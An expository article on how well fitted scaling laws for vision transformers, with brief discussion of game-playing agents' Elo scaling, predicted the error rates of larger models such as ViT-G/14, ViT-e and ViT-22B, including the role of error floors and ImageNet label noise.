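# How well scaling laws for vision models and game-playing agents predicted larger systems

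## What it takes for a scaling law to predict a larger system

A scaling law, in machine learning, is a fitted formula that relates a system's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Researchers usually measure computation, or compute, in arithmetic operations, though some report chip-days instead. Before paying to train a very large system, an engineer can estimate its performance by training a series of small ones, fitting a curve to their results and extending the curve.

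Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace scaling laws to work from the 1990s on how models improve with more data. Scaling laws became a standard tool after 2020, when researchers showed that the prediction error of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. Others soon fitted similar curves to image classifiers, models that match images with text, and agents that play games. Fitting a curve to small training runs is easier than forecasting a larger system, because the forecast depends on the curve's shape beyond the fitted range (the sizes, data or compute that the small runs cover), and curves with quite different shapes can fit the same runs.

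### The curve and its floor

The simplest scaling law is a power law, E = aC^(−b), where E is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted positive constants. Taking logarithms gives log E = log a − b log C, so the law is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b). With b = 0.155 that factor is 0.70, so an error of 40% falls to 28% and then to 19.6%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, which is nearly 90 times in this case.

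Under a pure power law, error approaches zero as scale increases, but in real systems it may not. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, found that the performance of their largest image models was levelling off, so they added a constant to get a saturating power law, E = aC^(−b) + c. In this formula, c is the floor, the error that no amount of scale removes. The constant makes the curve flatten on log-log axes. Subtracting c makes it straight again, as Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, but that requires a good estimate of c.

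Such an estimate is hard to get from small runs. The two invented curves below have floors of zero and 6%, and the fit covers compute from 1 to 100.

| Compute | No floor: 40C^(−0.155) | Floor of 6%: 34C^(−0.199) + 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| 100 (largest run in the fit) | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7% | 8.2% |

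Inside the fitted range, the curves never differ by more than about half a percentage point, because the second curve's steeper exponent makes up for its higher floor. Ordinary scatter between training runs could hide a difference that small. At a compute of 1,000,000, the second curve predicts an error of 8.2%, of which 6 points are the floor, so most of the forecast comes from the parameter that the small runs constrained least.

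The extrapolation distance, which is how many times larger the predicted system is than the largest one in the fit, therefore matters a great deal. In the last row of the table it is 10,000. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty in the exponent alone widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of this distance, and uncertainty about the floor widens it further. The distance also depends on whether size is measured in parameters or compute. Lourie and colleagues fitted language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curve at 268 million, about eight times larger. If training data grow in proportion to parameters, the same jump is about 64-fold in compute.

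Real fits show the same weakness as the invented ones. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 training runs from four small model sizes and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. They concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the same 245 language-model results. One formula treats model size and data as separate contributions to the loss, and the other lets them interact. The estimated floor was 1.91 with the first formula and 1.85 with the second. Refitting either formula on different subsets of the data moved its floor by only 0.01 or 0.02, so a narrow error bar on a floor can omit most of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of formula. An error in the floor can also distort the estimated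 exponent, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

Before that, researchers have to decide which runs to fit. Training a small model for a very long time wastes compute, and so does stopping a large model too early. Researchers therefore often keep only the compute frontier, the best performance that any run reached at each level of compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) built such frontiers from about 200 agents for the board game Hex. The accuracy of a frontier depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for good training settings. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations no scaling law was visible, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are the most sensitive to these settings. If a team tunes its small models carelessly, they perform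 worse than they could, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for the large system too optimistic.

### Error rate, loss and Elo

The usual measure for image classifiers is the error rate, the share of test images the system gets wrong. Most published results use ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Researchers train on one part and report accuracy on a separate validation set.

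The classifiers in the best-known scaling studies are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the sequence of patches as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and found that it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, the older standard, once trained on very large image collections.

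Language models have a different measure, cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, such as the next word or word fragment in a text. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, the loss on that item is 1.61 (using natural logarithms); at 0.4 it is 0.92. Such an improvement can leave the error rate unchanged. If an image classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.5 throughout, raising the right class from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the loss, but the wrong class still comes first and the image still counts as an error. Loss can therefore change smoothly while accuracy jumps or plateaus, and success in forecasting one is weak evidence that the other can be forecast.

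Game-playing agents have no fixed test set, because a result depends on the opponent. Their usual measure is Elo, a rating scale from chess on which the difference between two players gives the expected result of a game between them. If the ratings are R_A and R_B, player A's expected score is

S_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Take ratings of 1,700 and 1,500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. In a game without draws, A wins 76% of the time. Draws change the reading: if a fifth of the games were drawn, the same score would mean that A wins 66% and loses 14%. In chess this is no small correction, since Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that evenly matched strong players draw between 35% and 55% of their games.

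Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute means that playing strength follows a power law in compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) defines strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A player's rating is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength. If strength grows as compute to the power α, the rating rises by 400α points for every tenfold increase in compute. An exponent of 0.5 gives 200 points, the advantage in the example above.

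### Where the limit is known

In a solved game, researchers can measure agents against perfect play. Adding the same constant to every Elo rating doesn't change the predicted results of games, so Jones could set perfect play in Hex at zero and state each agent's rating as a distance from it. Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four agents with a program that plays perfectly, so they could check directly why the agents' scaling curve flattened. It flattened only where the agents came within ten Elo points of that program.

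ImageNet has no error-free standard comparable to a perfect player in a game. People labelled the images, many of the labels are wrong, and some images have no single right answer. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that a little over 5.8% of labels are wrong.

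The error floor must be below 12%, because the largest model that Zhai and colleagues trained had an error of 9.55% against the original labels. If 12% of those labels are wrong, the model must have reproduced some of the wrong ones, presumably because labelling mistakes follow patterns that a network can learn. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* also describes a 2022 review in which experts examined 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models. In 298 cases, the model's answer was correct, the image was ambiguous or the label was faulty. These findings make a floor above zero plausible but don't establish its value. A fitted c for ImageNet is an estimate for one family of models and one training method, and there is no independent value to compare it with.

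A language model's loss also has a floor, because several next words are often reasonable and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. The height of that floor is equally uncertain.

### What each kind of test proves

In a held-out test, researchers already have the large results but leave them out of the fit. One way is to fit the runs below a compute threshold and measure the prediction error on the runs above it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) includes such a test, in which the formula with a floor predicted the held-out runs better than the formula without one.

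With this method, the small and large runs share their data and training recipe, so a failed prediction is evidence against the curve. A successful prediction is weaker evidence because researchers already know the held-out results when they choose the threshold and the formulas to try. Once those results have influenced the choice of formula, they are no longer an independent test of it. Lourie and colleagues reduced this problem by using models of 67 and 134 million parameters for validation and reserving models of 268 million for the final test.

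Results from one collection of runs may also not hold for another. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, their interacting formula predicted the loss of the most distant held-out models with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the separate-contributions formula. That comparison used three models, at about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. On a second collection, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal, at 2.3% and 2.5%.

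The strongest evidence that a scaling law can predict a larger system is a forecast published before anyone trains that system, because the forecaster cannot adjust the curve to fit the result. The forecast has to state the data and training method it assumes, or any miss can be blamed on a difference in either. Forecasters also have to report their failures, because a laboratory that makes ten private forecasts and publishes only the best one has shown very little.

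Retrospective comparisons are more common than held-out tests and harder to interpret. They compare an old curve with a later system that the people who fitted the curve did not have in mind. Their strength is that the curve could not have been tuned to that system. But the later system usually has different training data, a different architecture or a better recipe, and Zhao and Ren note that such changes can move both the floor and the slope. A failed prediction may therefore mean that the curve was wrong, or that it described a different kind of system. A successful prediction can also mislead, because a better recipe can make up for a curve that was too optimistic. A careful held-out test is a cleaner way to judge a formula, but a retrospective comparison comes closer to testing what a planner would have wanted to know, which is whether the old curve was useful for guessing what people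 would build next.

### Scoring the gain as well as the level

A scaling law's prediction can be close to the measured result and still be far off about the improvement. Suppose the best run in the fit classifies 78% of images correctly, the curve predicts 80% for a larger system, and that system reaches 79%. The error is only one percentage point, but that is half the predicted gain. A prediction of no improvement would also have been off by one point.

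Reporting a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss can make the error look small, because most of that total is irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove. Videau and colleagues, like many others, report error this way. Suppose the best small run has a loss of 2.10, the forecast for the larger system is 2.00, and the result is 2.04. The forecast is off by 2%, but 40% of the predicted improvement did not happen. Elo forecasts mostly avoid this problem because only differences between ratings are meaningful.

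The fraction of the predicted gain that a larger system achieves is a poor measure on its own when the predicted gain is small. If a curve predicts an improvement of 0.2 points and repeated training runs differ by 0.1, that fraction is largely due to chance. A fair test needs a predicted gain well above this noise, which usually requires extrapolating a long way, where the forecast also depends most on the curve's floor.

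## The 2021 fit for vision transformers and where it bent

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020, they plotted its accuracy against training compute and saw no sign of accuracy levelling off. Their largest model, ViT-H/14, took about 2,500 TPUv3 core-days to train. (A core-day is one day of running one of the two cores on a TPUv3, a Google machine-learning chip.) The next year, Zhai and colleagues extended training past 10,000 core-days and found that the curve bent at both ends of this wider range.

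### The runs and the two error rates

The researchers trained models of eleven shapes, from 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters. Each model's name has a letter for its size and a number for the width in pixels of the patches it cuts images into, so L/16 is a "large" model with 16-pixel patches. Smaller patches mean more patches per image and more computation. The two largest models were g/14, with 1 billion parameters, and G/14, with 1.8 billion.

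Most of the runs used JFT-3B, a private Google collection of nearly 3 billion images, or subsets of it as small as 30 million. A partly automatic process labeled the images using roughly 30,000 labels, and it labeled many of them wrongly. Zhai and colleagues removed images that nearly duplicated images in the test collections. A later version of the paper added runs on 1 to 13 million public images. Compute ranged from less than 1 core-day to more than 10,000 core-days.

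The paper reports two error rates on ImageNet. For 10-shot error, the researchers froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using ten labelled images from each of the 1,000 classes, or less than 1% of ImageNet's training set. For fine-tuned error, they continued training the whole network on the full training set. G/14 had a 10-shot error of 15.1% and a fine-tuned error of 9.55%.

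The 10-shot figure is better for studying scale, because every model received images of the same size and the linear fit has an exact solution, whereas fine-tuning gave the largest models advantages. Most models were fine-tuned on images 384 pixels wide, but g/14 and G/14 used images 518 pixels wide, and only G/14 had its weights averaged over the course of fine-tuning. However, a different training recipe could have moved the whole 10-shot curve, because Zhai and colleagues found that penalising large weights in the final layer much more heavily than elsewhere improved few-shot accuracy while lowering accuracy on the JFT labels the network was learning to predict.

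Many points on the curve also come from the same training run. The researchers took one long run and branched off at several points, each time lowering the learning rate to zero over a short final phase. This used much less compute than a separate run for every training length, but neighbouring points for one model share most of their training, so they are not independent measurements.

### The formula and its four constants

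Zhai and colleagues fitted the compute frontier with

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c,

where E is the error as a fraction and C is the compute in core-days. This is a saturating power law with one extra constant, d. A figure in Zhai and colleagues' conference version gives the fitted values:

| Error measured | Training images | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-shot | JFT-3B and subsets | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
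| Fine-tuned | JFT-3B and subsets | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10-shot | ImageNet-21k | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.57 |

In the first row, the error floor, c, is 12%. The constant a is the error above the floor when C + d equals 1, which is 63 percentage points. The exponent b sets how fast that excess shrinks. Since 10^(−0.32) is 0.48, each tenfold increase in compute removes about half of it. The formula gives an error of 67% at 1 core-day, 42% at 10, 26% at 100, 19% at 1,000 and 15% at 10,000. The gain from a tenfold increase falls from 25 points at the start to less than 4 at the end.

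The constant d matters only for the runs with the least compute. A pure power law goes to infinity as compute approaches zero, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%, and even a program that always guesses the same class is sometimes right. The smallest models therefore did better than a power law would predict. Adding d to the compute flattens the left end of the curve. At 1 core-day it lowers the predicted error from 75% to 67%, and at 100 core-days it changes the prediction by only 0.02 points.

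The constant d makes the curve fit the smallest models. The formula is meaningless below their scale, so d does not describe an untrained network. With no compute, the 10-shot formula gives an error of 90%, although random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 99.9%. The fine-tuning formula gives an impossible 139%.

The constant c produces the bend at the other end, where the largest models levelled off. A floor in cross-entropy loss is usually attributed to randomness in the data, but Zhai and colleagues pointed out that this explanation does not apply to an error rate. They suggested instead that ImageNet itself has a performance ceiling. As further evidence, they compared G/14 with the older H/14. G/14 was 1.9 points more accurate on the original labels but only 0.09 points more accurate on a relabelled version of the same test.

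### Both bends in the published tables

Between the two ends, the relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes for a little over two of the more than four orders of magnitude of compute that the study covered.

The paper's tables show the same thing in numbers. They list the GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations, that each model uses per image and the number of training steps in each run. Multiplying the two gives a measure of compute that is good enough for comparing runs, because the number of images per step and the extra compute for updating the weights multiply every run by about the same factor. (The largest models used bigger batches, but the tables convert their steps to the standard batch of 4,096 images.) Zhai and colleagues did not publish the calculations below, which use this measure and the 10-shot errors of models trained on the 3-billion-image set.

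A pure power law through two runs on the frontier has an exponent equal to the steepness of the line between them on log-log axes. This exponent is 0.13 among the smallest models, from s/28 at 20,000 steps to S/32 at 60,000. It rises to between 0.16 and 0.18 from there to B/16 at 400,000 steps, then falls to about 0.14 from B/16 to L/16 and 0.15 from L/16 to g/14. From g/14 at 1.2 million steps to G/14 at 5 million, it is only 0.05. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute with an exponent of 0.05, compared with about 70 times with an exponent of 0.16.

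### A small model or a small dataset can also stall

An individual model's error can stop falling before the whole family reaches its error floor. Ti/16, with 5.5 million parameters, was too small to benefit from extra data. Its 10-shot error was about 48% after 4 million training steps on every JFT dataset, from 30 million images to 3 billion.

L/16 had the opposite problem. Its error never fell much below 28% on 30 million images (27% in the paper's text), but reached 19% on the larger sets. Training longer on the small set raised the error from 27.8% after 400,000 steps to 32.8% after 4 million, because the network overfitted to images it had seen hundreds of times.

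Such runs drop off the compute frontier once a larger model overtakes them. Larger models also learn more from each image. Ti/16 needed nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same 10-shot error. Zhai and colleagues concluded that staying on the frontier requires increasing model size and compute together.

At the top of the range, however, the study had no larger model than G/14 and no larger dataset than 3 billion images for comparison, so a shortage of either model size or data could look the same as an error floor. G/14 processed about 20 billion images, or about seven passes through the dataset, while B/32 had covered only a sixth of it after 120,000 steps.

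The tables allow a rough check on whether that repetition mattered. After 400,000 steps on the 300-million-image set, L/16 had seen each image between five and six times, and its error was 23.0%, compared with 23.2% on the full collection. By 1.2 million steps it had seen each image 16 times, and its error was 1.7 points higher than on the full collection. Seven passes would probably have raised L/16's error only slightly. G/14 has six times as many parameters and may have needed more fresh data, so a shortage could still have affected it.

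The choice of model shapes is another possible cause. Zhai and colleagues chose dimensions for g/14 and G/14 that would fit in their chips' memory, following earlier advice to increase depth, width and the other dimensions together. They did not test which shapes gave the lowest error at that size. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) later optimised the shape for g/14's compute budget and produced a model 2.5 times smaller, which supports the view that the 2021 frontier depended partly on the shapes chosen. The two largest models also trained with up to 32,768 images per step instead of 4,096, to speed up training. They therefore made fewer updates for the same number of images, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

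### Predicting G/14 from smaller runs

Suppose someone had stopped at L/16 and 400,000 steps and wanted to predict G/14. The simplest method is to draw a straight line on log-log axes through two frontier runs. B/32 at 120,000 steps had a 10-shot error of 43.6%, and L/16 at 400,000 steps had an error of 23.2%. Their computes, in GFLOPs times thousands of steps, are 8.7 × 120 = 1,044 and 122.9 × 400 = 49,160. The exponent is

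b = log(43.6/23.2) / log(49,160/1,044) = 0.164.

G/14 ran for the equivalent of 5 million steps at 965.3 GFLOPs, 98 times the compute of the L/16 run. The line therefore predicts an error of 23.2 × 98^(−0.164), or 10.9%, but the measured error was 15.1%.

A saturating power law has three constants (d is negligible for runs this large), so it needs a third run. B/16 at 400,000 steps had an error of 27.6% and a compute of 35.1 × 400 = 14,040. The curve passes through all three points when

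(43.6 − c)/(27.6 − c) = (14,040/1,044)^b and (27.6 − c)/(23.2 − c) = (49,160/14,040)^b.

Solving these numerically gives b = 0.283 and a floor of c = 12.85%. L/16 is 10.35 points above that floor, so the prediction for G/14 is 12.85 + 10.35 × 98^(−0.283), or 15.7%.

The two forms miss on opposite sides. The straight line is 4.2 points too low and the saturating curve 0.6 points too high. From L/16 to G/14 the error actually fell by 8.1 points. The straight line promised a fall of 12.3 points, half as much again, and the saturating curve promised 7.5. The same two curves also give predictions for the runs in between:

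| Run | Compute relative to L/16 at 400,000 steps | Measured error | Straight line | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/16, 1.2 million steps | 3 | 20.3% | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| g/14, 400,000 steps | 4.3 | 18.7% | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| g/14, 1.2 million steps | 13 | 16.7% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| g/14, 4 million steps | 43 | 15.7% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| G/14, 5 million steps | 98 | 15.1% | 10.9% | 15.7% |

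Neither form is clearly better up to about 13 times the compute. The straight line is closer for g/14 at 400,000 steps, so a researcher who tested both forms on that run alone would have chosen the wrong one. The difference becomes clear only at 43 times the compute and beyond, where the straight line is off by more than 3 points.

The saturating curve's success is less secure than it looks, because its three constants were fitted to only three points and any scatter in the runs directly changes the fitted floor. The same three models also trained on the 1-billion-image set for the same numbers of steps, and their errors were 44.1%, 27.8% and 23.1%, each within half a point of the earlier figure. For B/32 the difference can hardly be due to the size of the dataset, because 120,000 steps cover only half a billion images and neither set had to repeat any. Yet fitting the curve to these errors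 lowers the floor to 10.9% and the prediction for G/14 to 14.6%, which is slightly too low. If B/16's error in the original fit had been half a point lower, at 27.1%, the prediction would have been 17.6% and the floor 16.3%, which is higher than the error G/14 actually achieved.

So the saturating curve's prediction could have been too high or too low, by up to about 2.5 points, depending on small differences between runs. The straight line gives 10.9% with one set of runs and 10.7% with the other, which is steadier but much less accurate. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) shows the same weakness in saturating curves when the horizontal axis is the number of training images. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early results of a B/16 model almost equally well, and the best-fitting curve did not extrapolate best.

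The firmest result of this held-out test is that a pure power law matching the middle of the frontier would have badly overstated the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

### Different data, different floor

Because JFT-3B is private, Zhai and colleagues repeated the study with ImageNet-21k, a public collection of about 14 million images that includes the standard ImageNet. They trained four smaller models, from Ti/16 to B/16, on subsets of 1.3 to 13 million images. The same type of formula fitted the results, which they took as evidence that their conclusions generalise.

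The constants, however, changed a great deal. The 10-shot error floor is 24% on ImageNet-21k, twice the 12% found with JFT-3B. At 100 core-days, the ImageNet-21k formula gives 30% and the JFT-3B formula gives 26%. Extrapolated to 10,000 core-days, they give 24% and 15%.

Both floors describe the same test of the same kind of network. ImageNet's images and labels cannot impose a limit of 24% error, since networks trained on JFT-3B went far below it. In the ImageNet-21k fit, c must largely reflect the limited training data and range of models. The 12% floor may likewise partly reflect JFT-3B and the models the researchers were able to train, as well as ImageNet itself.

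The researchers also measured few-shot error on three other image collections. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and for a set of bird photographs. The fit was poorer for Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs. Zhai and colleagues wrote in a caption that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal". By the top of the range, little error remained to predict on Pets, and the order of the models had become unreliable. G/14 had a 10-shot error of 2.5% on Pets, while the longest run of the smaller g/14 had 2.3%. G/14 was also a full percentage point worse than g/14 on the birds, although it was better on ImageNet.

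### A description without a forecast

The paper does not test its formula on a larger system. G/14 is the last point on the frontier that the curve describes, so the curve's closeness to it shows how well a formula with four constants fits the runs. Zhai and colleagues did not report fitting the curve to the smaller models and then checking it against G/14. They also warned that their conclusions might not hold beyond the scale they had studied or for networks other than vision transformers.

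Even if the curve only describes the data, its accuracy can be checked at the upper end, using G/14. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates from a plot that G/14 took more than 30,000 core-days to train. At 30,000 core-days, the 10-shot formula gives an error of 14.3%, compared with a measured 15.1%, and the fine-tuning formula gives 9.7%, compared with 9.55%. The published constants have only two decimal places, and rounding could account for nearly all of the 10-shot gap.

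*CoAtNet* also supports the warning about other networks. Its design combines convolution with the attention mechanism of transformers. After training on JFT-3B and fine-tuning on ImageNet, it reached an error of 9.12% with about two-thirds of G/14's compute. The 2021 formula predicts 9.8% for that amount of compute, around 20,000 core-days. The 0.7-point gap is large this close to the fitted floor. Under the formula, increasing compute from 20,000 to 300,000 core-days would lower the error by only half a point, less than the change of architecture did.

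The formula implied that larger vision transformers would bring only small gains. Raising compute from 30,000 to 300,000 core-days would lower the 10-shot error from 14.3% to 13.1% and the fine-tuned error from 9.7% to 9.3%. Google later trained two larger vision transformers, ViT-e and ViT-22B, so the old curve can be compared with models outside its fitted range.

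## Larger vision transformers and the ceiling of ImageNet

After ViT-G/14, the 1.8-billion-parameter model at the end of the 2021 curve, Google trained two larger vision transformers. *PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ViT-e, a 3.9-billion-parameter model that serves as the visual part of PaLI, a system that captions images and answers questions about them. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer at the time. Neither team compared its model with the 2021 formula, so the comparison below is retrospective and needs some arithmetic that neither paper contains.

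### More parameters but fewer images

ViT-e's training closely followed G/14's. It used the same JFT-3B dataset and ran for 1 million steps of 16,384 images each, or 16.4 billion images in all. The main difference is that the researchers ran the last 100,000 steps twice, cropping the images differently each time, and averaged the two sets of weights.

ViT-22B needed larger changes. When Dehghani and colleagues scaled up the standard design, training failed at around 8 billion parameters. The scores that determine how strongly each image patch draws on the others grew above 50,000, nearly all the weight went to single patches, and the loss began to rise after an initial fall. The team fixed this by normalising the inputs to those scores. They also ran two parts of each layer in parallel and used a version of JFT extended to about 4 billion images. ViT-22B processed 11.6 billion images, about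 three passes through the collection and little more than half as many as G/14.

Compute again means the number of images times the operations per image. Chen and colleagues list 1,980 GFLOPs per image for ViT-e and 965 for G/14. Dehghani and colleagues give no figure for ViT-22B, but a transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for every patch, so 22.2 billion parameters and 256 patches give about 11,300 GFLOPs per image. The same rule gives figures within 3% of those listed for the two smaller models. By this measure, ViT-e used about 1.6 times G/14's compute, and ViT-22B about 6.7 times. These extrapolations are short, much shorter than the parameter counts suggest.

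### The 2021 formula against the results

The formula takes compute in TPUv3 core-days, and there are two ways to estimate G/14's total. Dai and colleagues read more than 30,000 core-days off a plot. *Getting ViT in Shape* states that the smaller g/14 took 210,000 core-hours, or 8,750 core-days, and G/14 performed 2.3 times as many operations, which implies about 20,000 core-days. The curve is so flat in this region that the choice of estimate changes each prediction by only about 0.1 points.

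Dehghani and colleagues measured the errors below by evaluating all three fine-tuned models with the same image preparation. Their figures are slightly higher than the original papers' 9.55% for G/14 and 9.1% for ViT-e.

| | ViT-G/14 | ViT-e | ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.8 billion | 3.9 billion | 22.2 billion |
| Images in the training collection | 3 billion | 3 billion | about 4 billion |
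| Images processed | 20.5 billion | 16.4 billion | 11.6 billion |
| Compute relative to G/14 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuned error, 2021 formula | 9.7–9.8% | 9.6–9.7% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned error, measured | 9.67% | 9.30% | 9.38% |

The formula predicted the error rates well, to within 0.4 points for ViT-e and almost exactly for ViT-22B. It was less accurate about how much each model would improve on G/14. It predicted an improvement of a little over 0.1 points for ViT-e, and the measured improvement was 0.37, about three times as much. For ViT-22B it predicted 0.34 to 0.39 points, and the measured improvement was 0.29. It also predicted that ViT-22B would outperform ViT-e, but ViT-e did slightly better with a quarter of the compute.

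These differences are too small to show much about the curve. Zhai and colleagues found that G/14's accuracy varied by about 0.03 points between fine-tuning runs, so ViT-e's advantage over G/14 is probably real, but some of it could come from averaging two sets of weights or from fine-tuning on slightly larger images (560 pixels wide instead of 518). ViT-22B had a modified architecture and was trained on a larger collection of images. The published floor of 9% is also rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 8.5% to 9.5%. That half-point of uncertainty in either direction is larger than any gap in the table.

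The 10-shot formula offers no better test, which leaves the 2021 fit without a clean test on either ViT-e or ViT-22B. The formula predicts an error of about 14% for ViT-e and a little over 13% for ViT-22B, but Dehghani and colleagues plotted their few-shot results without printing the numbers. They warned that ViT-22B may be at a disadvantage in few-shot tests. It represents each image with 6,144 numbers, compared with 1,664 for G/14, and a classifier with that many inputs overfits more easily when it has few examples.

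The comparison does support the formula's main qualitative implication, that ImageNet error would barely fall. In the middle of the 2021 range, 10-shot error fell with an exponent of about 0.16. At that rate, 6.7 times as much compute would remove about a quarter of the error. When Dehghani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen network's outputs, using the whole ImageNet training set, ViT-22B's error was 10.5%, only 5% lower than G/14's 11.0%.

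### Where size still helped

The same frozen networks and linear classifiers can also classify other images. ImageNet-v2 is a newer collection that imitates the way ImageNet's creators gathered the original test. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions. ReaL is a corrected set of labels for the original test images. Dehghani and colleagues' results give these error rates:

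| Test | ViT-G/14 | ViT-e | ViT-22B | Share of G/14's error removed by ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | 11.0% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 5% |
| ImageNet, ReaL labels | 9.4% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 4% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 18.7% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 10% |
| ObjectNet | 30.5% | 28.5% | 25.7% | 16% |
| ImageNet-A | 21.2% | 18.4% | 16.2% | 24% |
| ImageNet-R | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 31% |

The networks were still improving at recognising objects while their ImageNet scores hardly moved. The contrast is sharpest after fine-tuning, where ViT-22B did slightly worse than ViT-e on ImageNet but 4.2 points better on ObjectNet. Dehghani and colleagues also tested the models without any training on ImageNet, by translating their JFT labels directly into ImageNet classes. The translation is imperfect and lowers every score, but ViT-22B still reached 78.5% on the original ImageNet test, compared with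 76.7% for ViT-e and 76.6% for G/14. Its 1.8-point lead over ViT-e disappeared after training on ImageNet's own labels.

Harder classification tasks show a similar pattern. On iNaturalist 2017, which has 5,089 fine-grained categories of living things, accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 66.7% for G/14 to 67.8% for ViT-e and 70.0% for ViT-22B.

Some of the largest gains came in tasks that have little to do with naming objects. Dehghani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate distances in driving scenes from each vision model's frozen features. With ViT-L, a much smaller vision transformer trained on less data, 59% of the estimates were within about 10% of the true distance. That share rose to 63% with ViT-e and 70% with ViT-22B. On two video-classification tests, ViT-22B beat ViT-e by 1.5 and 1.3 points.

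Segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, gave a more mixed result. The usual score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The larger model, ViT-22B, did better with few labelled examples, scoring 44.7 to G/14's 42.4 when trained on only 1,200 labelled images. With the full training set, G/14 was ahead, at 55.6 to 54.9.

Chen and colleagues found the same split between ImageNet and other tasks when they compared ViT-e with G/14. They described ViT-e as "only marginally better" on ImageNet, but replacing G/14 with ViT-e inside PaLI raised the average score on seven captioning and question-answering tests by 3.2 points. Enlarging PaLI's language model from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the average by 3.1 points, although it added about six times as many parameters as the switch to ViT-e.

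### Wrong labels among the remaining errors

If the networks were still improving, ImageNet's labels are an obvious possible cause of the plateau. To investigate this, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected a new set of labels, called ReaL, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). ReaL can list several acceptable classes for an image, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. The new labels removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The researchers also scored the original labels as if a model had produced them, and found that the best models were beginning to score higher than the labels. At that level of accuracy, the original test can penalise a model for correct answers and reward it for repeating labelling mistakes.

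Zhai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. ReaL was the relabelled test on which G/14 (90.81%) barely beat the older ViT-H/14 (90.72%), despite its clear lead on the original labels. The comparison with BiT-L, a large convolutional network from 2020, is more telling:

| | BiT-L | ViT-G/14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | 87.5% | 90.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet, ReaL labels | 90.5% | 90.8% | 0.3 points |
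| ObjectNet | 58.7% | 70.5% | 11.8 points |

BiT-L was clearly worse than G/14 at recognising objects, but the two scored almost the same on a test with corrected labels. G/14 led by 2.9 points on the original labels, and most of that lead disappeared when several answers were acceptable. This suggests that much of the lead came from predicting which of several reasonable labels ImageNet uses.

Other models get almost the same score. In the main comparisons of leading models in Zhai and colleagues, Dehghani and colleagues and *Getting ViT in Shape*, fine-tuned networks with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters all score between 90.3% and 91.1% on ReaL. These include both convolutional networks and transformers, so the limit probably isn't specific to one kind of model.

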